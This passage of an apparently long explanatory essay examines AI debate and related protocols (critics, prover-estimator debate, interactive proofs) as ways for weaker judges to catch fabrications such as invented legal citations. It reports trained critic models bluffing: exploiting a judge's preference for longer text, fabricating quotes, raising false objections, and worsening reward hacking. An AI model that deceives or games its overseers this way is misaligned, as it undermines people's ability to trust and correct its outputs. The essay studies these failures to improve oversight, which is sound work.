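(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The absolute gain is only about two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that is almost as good only briefly. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak.

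One debate shows how a critic can help a judge that can't solve the problem. The solver claimed a minimum of about 15.86 for an algebraic expression, and the critic objected that no permitted values could produce it. The judge tried at length to find the true minimum, about 15.97, and failed. But it confirmed the objection and rejected the solution.

The researchers also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its visible answer limited to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver quickly misled this judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, and letting the solver reply improved it further, almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. The reply did not help the normal judge.

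### Critics that learned to bluff

These results depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each objection. In early trials without a limit, the critic's objections grew much longer. The judge tended to favour longer text, so the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers think that training with debate will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and used bold type for emphasis. A tight limit also has a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

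The critic also has the advantage of going second, so it can tailor its objection to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

In most runs, the critic had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. It often conceded that solutions were correct early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic instructed instead to present the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way. This happened because a critic gets almost no reward for admitting that a solution is right, while a false objection gets 0.125 if it wins one vote in eight and no penalty if it fails.

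Some of these bluffs failed. In one debate, the solver found both correct values in a geometric sequence problem. The critic claimed the solver had contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and upheld the solution.

The weakened judge was much easier to fool. The critic's job was to expose errors, but with this judge it relied mainly on bluffs. The researchers report that it "routinely fabricates direct quotes" from the solution or falsely claims that the solver misread the problem. The judge had the solution and could have caught a false quotation by comparing the words. A quote checker like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment could have done this automatically, but this debate had none.

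Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a different emphasis. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. A solver can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the judge still accepts right solutions three times as often as wrong ones. Training therefore still favours right solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them.

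The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to what each model could do before training. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve and judge most of their easier problems, and the DeepMind researchers think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. DeepMind's model still had room to improve at both solving problems and criticizing solutions. The explanation is plausible, but neither experiment isolates it, and DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge when the critic had no word limit. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still described preventing such exploitation as "an open challenge".

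### Whether the critic's honesty matters

In their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind argue that the critic may lie so long as the solver improves, because after training a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They concede that the critic's capital letters and talk of "irrefutable" flaws fell short of this ideal.

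One result supports their view. The researchers told both sides to mislead the weakened judge, and the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver stopped giving deliberately wrong answers and reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate.

This defence works for training a solver but not for finding fabrications in a particular document. A court can't discard the accuser and keep the benefit, because a false accusation of fabrication may decide the case. The blog post also suggests that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour. The critic's honesty would then matter again, because people would act on its objections.

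### Making false objections costly

A penalty for false objections would remove the incentive to bluff only if someone could identify enough of the bluffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bluff earns the critic an average reward of 0.125 before penalties, and that the penalty for each exposed bluff is 0.5. If a checker exposes 90% of bluffs, the average penalty is 0.45 and the critic loses by bluffing. If it exposes 20%, the average penalty is 0.10 and the critic still gains. The judge can't reliably act as this checker, because the bluffs that need penalizing are the ones it accepted as valid objections.

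*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method with such a checker. One model writes a short biography, and a critic picks out a claim it judges to be wrong. A separate program then checks whether the biography contains that claim and whether Wikipedia supports it. The critic is rewarded only if the claim is there and is wrong, so it gets nothing for an invented quotation or a false alarm, however persuasive.

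With eight-sentence biographies, debate training raised the larger of two models from 65.3% correct facts to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. In debate, the critic directs the neutral checker to the likeliest errors, so the checker spends less effort on facts that are already right. The test covered only 50 people, and the researchers used the same program to train the model and to score it. The comparison also measures how good the biographies became, not the share of false facts each method would find in a given biography.

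With the program's real verdicts, the smaller model improved from 61.9% correct facts to 81.7%. When the researchers replaced those verdicts with random ones, it ended at 60.7%. The adversarial setup therefore did not help without a reliable check on the critic.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In DeepMind's early trials, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's results point the other way, since a more hostile critic added little, but they came without any training. *RLAC* suggests one reason training may matter. In its programming tests, the share of an unchanging critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the solver learned to avoid them. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept learning. On biographies, the share of correct facts was slightly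 higher with the unchanging critic, at 82.5%, but only because the writer had learned to say less.

The DeepMind researchers used known answers to train two critics. The one trained to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but the one trained to bring the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict.

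### Mathematics and invented sources

None of these experiments tested invented court decisions or other sources. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a judge can check a proposed step by working it out, and researchers can compare the final answer with a known one. The DeepMind researchers expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in tasks without a definite answer.

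Their instructions to the judge do address invented sources. They warned the judge, which had no search tools, that the solver might "cite non-existent results as facts", and told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. Under this rule the judge doesn't need to look up the source, because a proof can be checked without it. A lawyer can't prove a precedent in the same way, since its authority comes from a court having decided it.

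Training a model through debate about legal citations would therefore require access to the records. Rewarding a critic for rejections encourages it equally to call real decisions fake and to expose invented ones, and a judge without a database could not tell which decisions were real.

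## Errors that neither debater can find

A critic with full access to the records can still fail to expose a falsehood. It may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error, or it may believe the same falsehood as its opponent and so have no objection to raise. By contrast, most of the lawyers who overlooked fake cases, including those on both sides in Withers, hadn't looked them up.

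### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano devised rules against several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, but found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

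Suppose a dishonest debater presents 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the false one. A judge with time to check 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding the error. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, the judge should be only 50.5% sure that it is sound after 20 steps pass. To be 95% sure, the judge would need to see 948 steps pass.

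The honest debater can insist that there is an error somewhere without being able to say where. This doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can do the same when the opposing argument is sound.

Barnes and Christiano use an example from number theory to show how a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater argues that it has none because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but a debater who could say which one for any *X* could use the answers to find the factors.

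They concede that this example probably wouldn't fool a judge, who could see that one debater's proof is much easier to check. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

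An honest model may also be unable to give a shorter argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short calculation of its own, while the version a person could follow is too long for the model to write out.

An invented citation is much easier to expose than an obfuscated argument. An opponent who suspects that one of 30 decisions is fake can look them all up in five hours and challenge the one that can't be found. A brief is closer to an obfuscated argument when all its cases are real but it stretches each of them slightly. The opponent may then be sure that the conclusion is wrong without finding any reading that is clearly false.

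### Debate with perfect players

Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason to hope that debaters could guide a judge through an argument too long to read. In 2018, they proved that debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of time. A judge who only checks a proof can decide just the problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

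A board game shows why two opponents can help a judge so much. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, with 30 options at each move, and the judge must decide whether the first player can always force a win. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play, far too many to examine. But if both players are perfect, the judge needs only to know the rules and watch them play one game to see who wins. Debaters similarly use each objection to select one branch of a huge argument, and the judge examines only the last step.

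The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know which branch to choose. Obfuscated arguments work because real debaters don't always know. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves. They had hoped that debate would let a judge trust conclusions well beyond that limit.

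A single party can also convince a limited judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering the judge's questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this older result doesn't make the opponent unnecessary. The single-party result requires a problem stated entirely in mathematics, while the debate result still holds when some steps depend on human judgment or on an outside source such as the web. The opponent therefore has a distinct theoretical role in problems where someone might invent a source.

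### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One model, the prover, states an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim into smaller ones. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim directly.

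The prover's reward in the last round is

*s*(*t* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's probability and *t* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover chooses *s*, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, which compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability that its estimates for the smaller claims imply.

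Suppose the prover splits an obfuscated argument with one hidden error into ten parts. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and says that one must be false. The prover picks a part and splits it into ten again, and the estimator gives each new part a 99% chance. If the prover says 99% is too low for a claim, it gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The claim is true 99 times in 100, so the prover gains nothing on average. Being able to say only that "one of these is wrong" is therefore a good answer here, though it left an honest debater stuck in the older kind of debate.

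A dishonest estimator could try to defeat a true argument by giving true claims low probabilities. An honest prover then follows the mistake from round to round, until the estimator contradicts itself or the person's judgment exposes the mistake. The rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for the prover's earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved guarantees for both sides. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any estimator, where *d* is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. For any prover, there is also an estimator with moderately more computing power that holds the prover's average reward to at most

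(share of questions answered correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is a small error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, an honest prover earns at least 0.004 per debate, while one that is right half the time earns at most 0.002 plus *η*. The difference favours honesty, but it is so small that training would need many debates to detect it.

The fragility *ρ* is the main restriction. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing when each of its smaller claims has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step can be enough to make the conclusion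 false, so *ρ* is 1,000.

If an argument is too fragile, the estimator can defeat it even when it is true. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest arguments that resemble them because they are long and fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could instead submit mathematical steps as computer-checkable proofs. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

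The guarantees also apply more to training than to a particular document, because they cover average rewards over many questions and don't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step. The proof's limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so the debaters would have to split arguments into very few parts at a time.

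### Mistakes that models share

Prover-estimator debate helps an honest debater that has detected an error. If both models treat the same false claim as true, the estimator gives it a high probability and the prover has no reason to object. The human judge may correct them, but only if the debate reaches that claim and the judge knows it is false.

Recent studies suggest that models share many mistakes about the law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The vote failed because models that made the same mistake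 often outnumbered those with the right answer.

The models had no access to search, so they could not look up the authorities they cited. An AI judge classified 5,140 numbered laws and other legal authorities that the models cited in longer answers. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the point, and 1.6% did not exist. A database lookup would catch the nonexistent authorities, even if every model treated the same fake law as real, but it would miss the real ones that did not support the point.

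The overlap between models' errors varies widely by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 when they predicted future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap when three newer models checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. Of their combined errors, 16.1% overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks, while two checkers that each erred independently 20% of the time would share about 11%. In programming, one model tended to invent extra requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

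Part of any overlap in the debaters' errors comes from the questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, but noted that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the truth. Two good lawyers might choose the same tempting wrong option without sharing any training.

### When both debaters are copies

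AI debate experiments, including those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, often use copies of one model for both sides, so the debaters have the same gaps in knowledge.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much a second review by the same model adds. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

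When the same model reviewed a document twice, 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both. If this figure and the 42.7% describe the same pairs of reviews, each review alone found about a third of the errors, and when one missed an error, the other missed it too about 85% of the time, compared with 67% if the reviews had been independent. In the survival formula, this corresponds to a dependence of roughly 0.5, which the nuclear engineers' handbook classes as high.

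The formula also fits the errors of AI judges. When two parties have the same chance *k* of a miss, the dependence *d* equals the correlation between their misses, and both miss with probability

*k*² + *dk*(1 − *k*)

The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula gives a 4.8% chance that two of them are wrong together, compared with 0.64% for independent judges. This ratio of 7.4 is close to the measured ratio of 7.7. A second judge would therefore catch only about 40% of the first judge's errors, instead of the 92% an independent judge would catch.

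The next table applies other correlations from the same study to fabrications, assuming that each debater alone would miss 100 of 1,000. The results are only illustrative because the correlations do not come from searches for fake sources.

| The two debaters | Correlation | Fabrications that both overlook, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| A leading model and a smaller open one | 0.07 | 16 |
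| Two versions of one small model from separate training runs | 0.36–0.39 | 42–45 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 60 |
| Complete dependence | 1 | 100 |

The pair of debaters whose errors are least correlated is not necessarily the best choice. A smaller model may miss far more than 100 fabrications on its own. Debate needs debaters that are equally strong but make different mistakes, and these two requirements may conflict.

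Copies can still correct each other, as the more successful critics did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Checking a solution is a different task from writing one, so a model may notice an error when checking that it missed when writing. A false belief about a fact is less likely to disappear when the model changes roles, as Schwartz's attempt to check *Varghese* with ChatGPT showed.

### Checking a single model

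If two models share a blind spot, adding the second may help less than checking the first independently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, describes a procedure with one model and no opponent. The model makes a claim, and a person repeatedly chooses something to check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a preset limit, such as 5%.

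Each check needs a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model outputs. For example, to check a claimed product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, the person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, the two sides still match at most half the time. The probability that a wrong product passes *n* checks, each with a new random list, is at most (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3.1% for five checks.

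People also make mistakes when they check. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, and a false claim passes a correct check with probability *q*, the limit for each check becomes

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, a false claim has a 55% chance of passing each check and a 5.0% chance of passing all five. But each added check can also reject a true claim through human error, so a true claim's chance of passing all five could fall to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

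This method requires the limit to hold at every round, given everything that has happened so far, but the checks don't have to be independent. A fresh random choice each round meets this requirement because the model can't prepare for it. If the same list of zeros and ones is used five times, the limit no longer holds, because a wrong product that passes once will pass every time.

The table shows how dependence can weaken a series of checks that each pass a false claim half the time on average. In the middle column, a false claim that has passed one check has a 75% chance of passing the next (a dependence of 0.5). In the last column, one false claim in ten is of a kind the checks never catch.

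| Checks passed | Independent checks | Dependence of 0.5 | One false claim in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 10% |

In the last column, the chance that a falsehood survives never falls below 10%, however many checks the person makes. A panel of AI checkers with a shared blind spot has the same kind of limit. Asking more models, or asking one model more often, helps catch only the falsehoods that at least one of them can recognize.

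Random checks also work poorly when a single rare error makes a claim false. The September study uses the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once. If one requirement fails and the person checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed random checks to reach the 5% limit. Checking all 100 requirements once would settle the question if the person made no mistakes. Similarly, if exactly one of a brief's 30 citations is fake and random lookups can repeat, it takes 89 passed lookups to reach the 5% limit, so it makes more sense to look up all 30.

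Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their theory of single-model proofs. Random spot-checks work if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. If a false conclusion requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 299 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer, even among a million answers. A legal argument that depends on a single precedent lacks this protection. Random checks could easily miss the precedent, whereas an opponent would probably start with it. The argument may still be stable in the sense that prover-estimator debate requires, because a small chance that the precedent is fake creates only an equally small chance that the conclusion fails.

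The September study has not tested its procedure on people, but it includes simulations in which a second model does the checking. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of 513 questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25.0% of the right ones. Haiku could challenge anything, but had no prescribed checks with a known chance of exposing an error.
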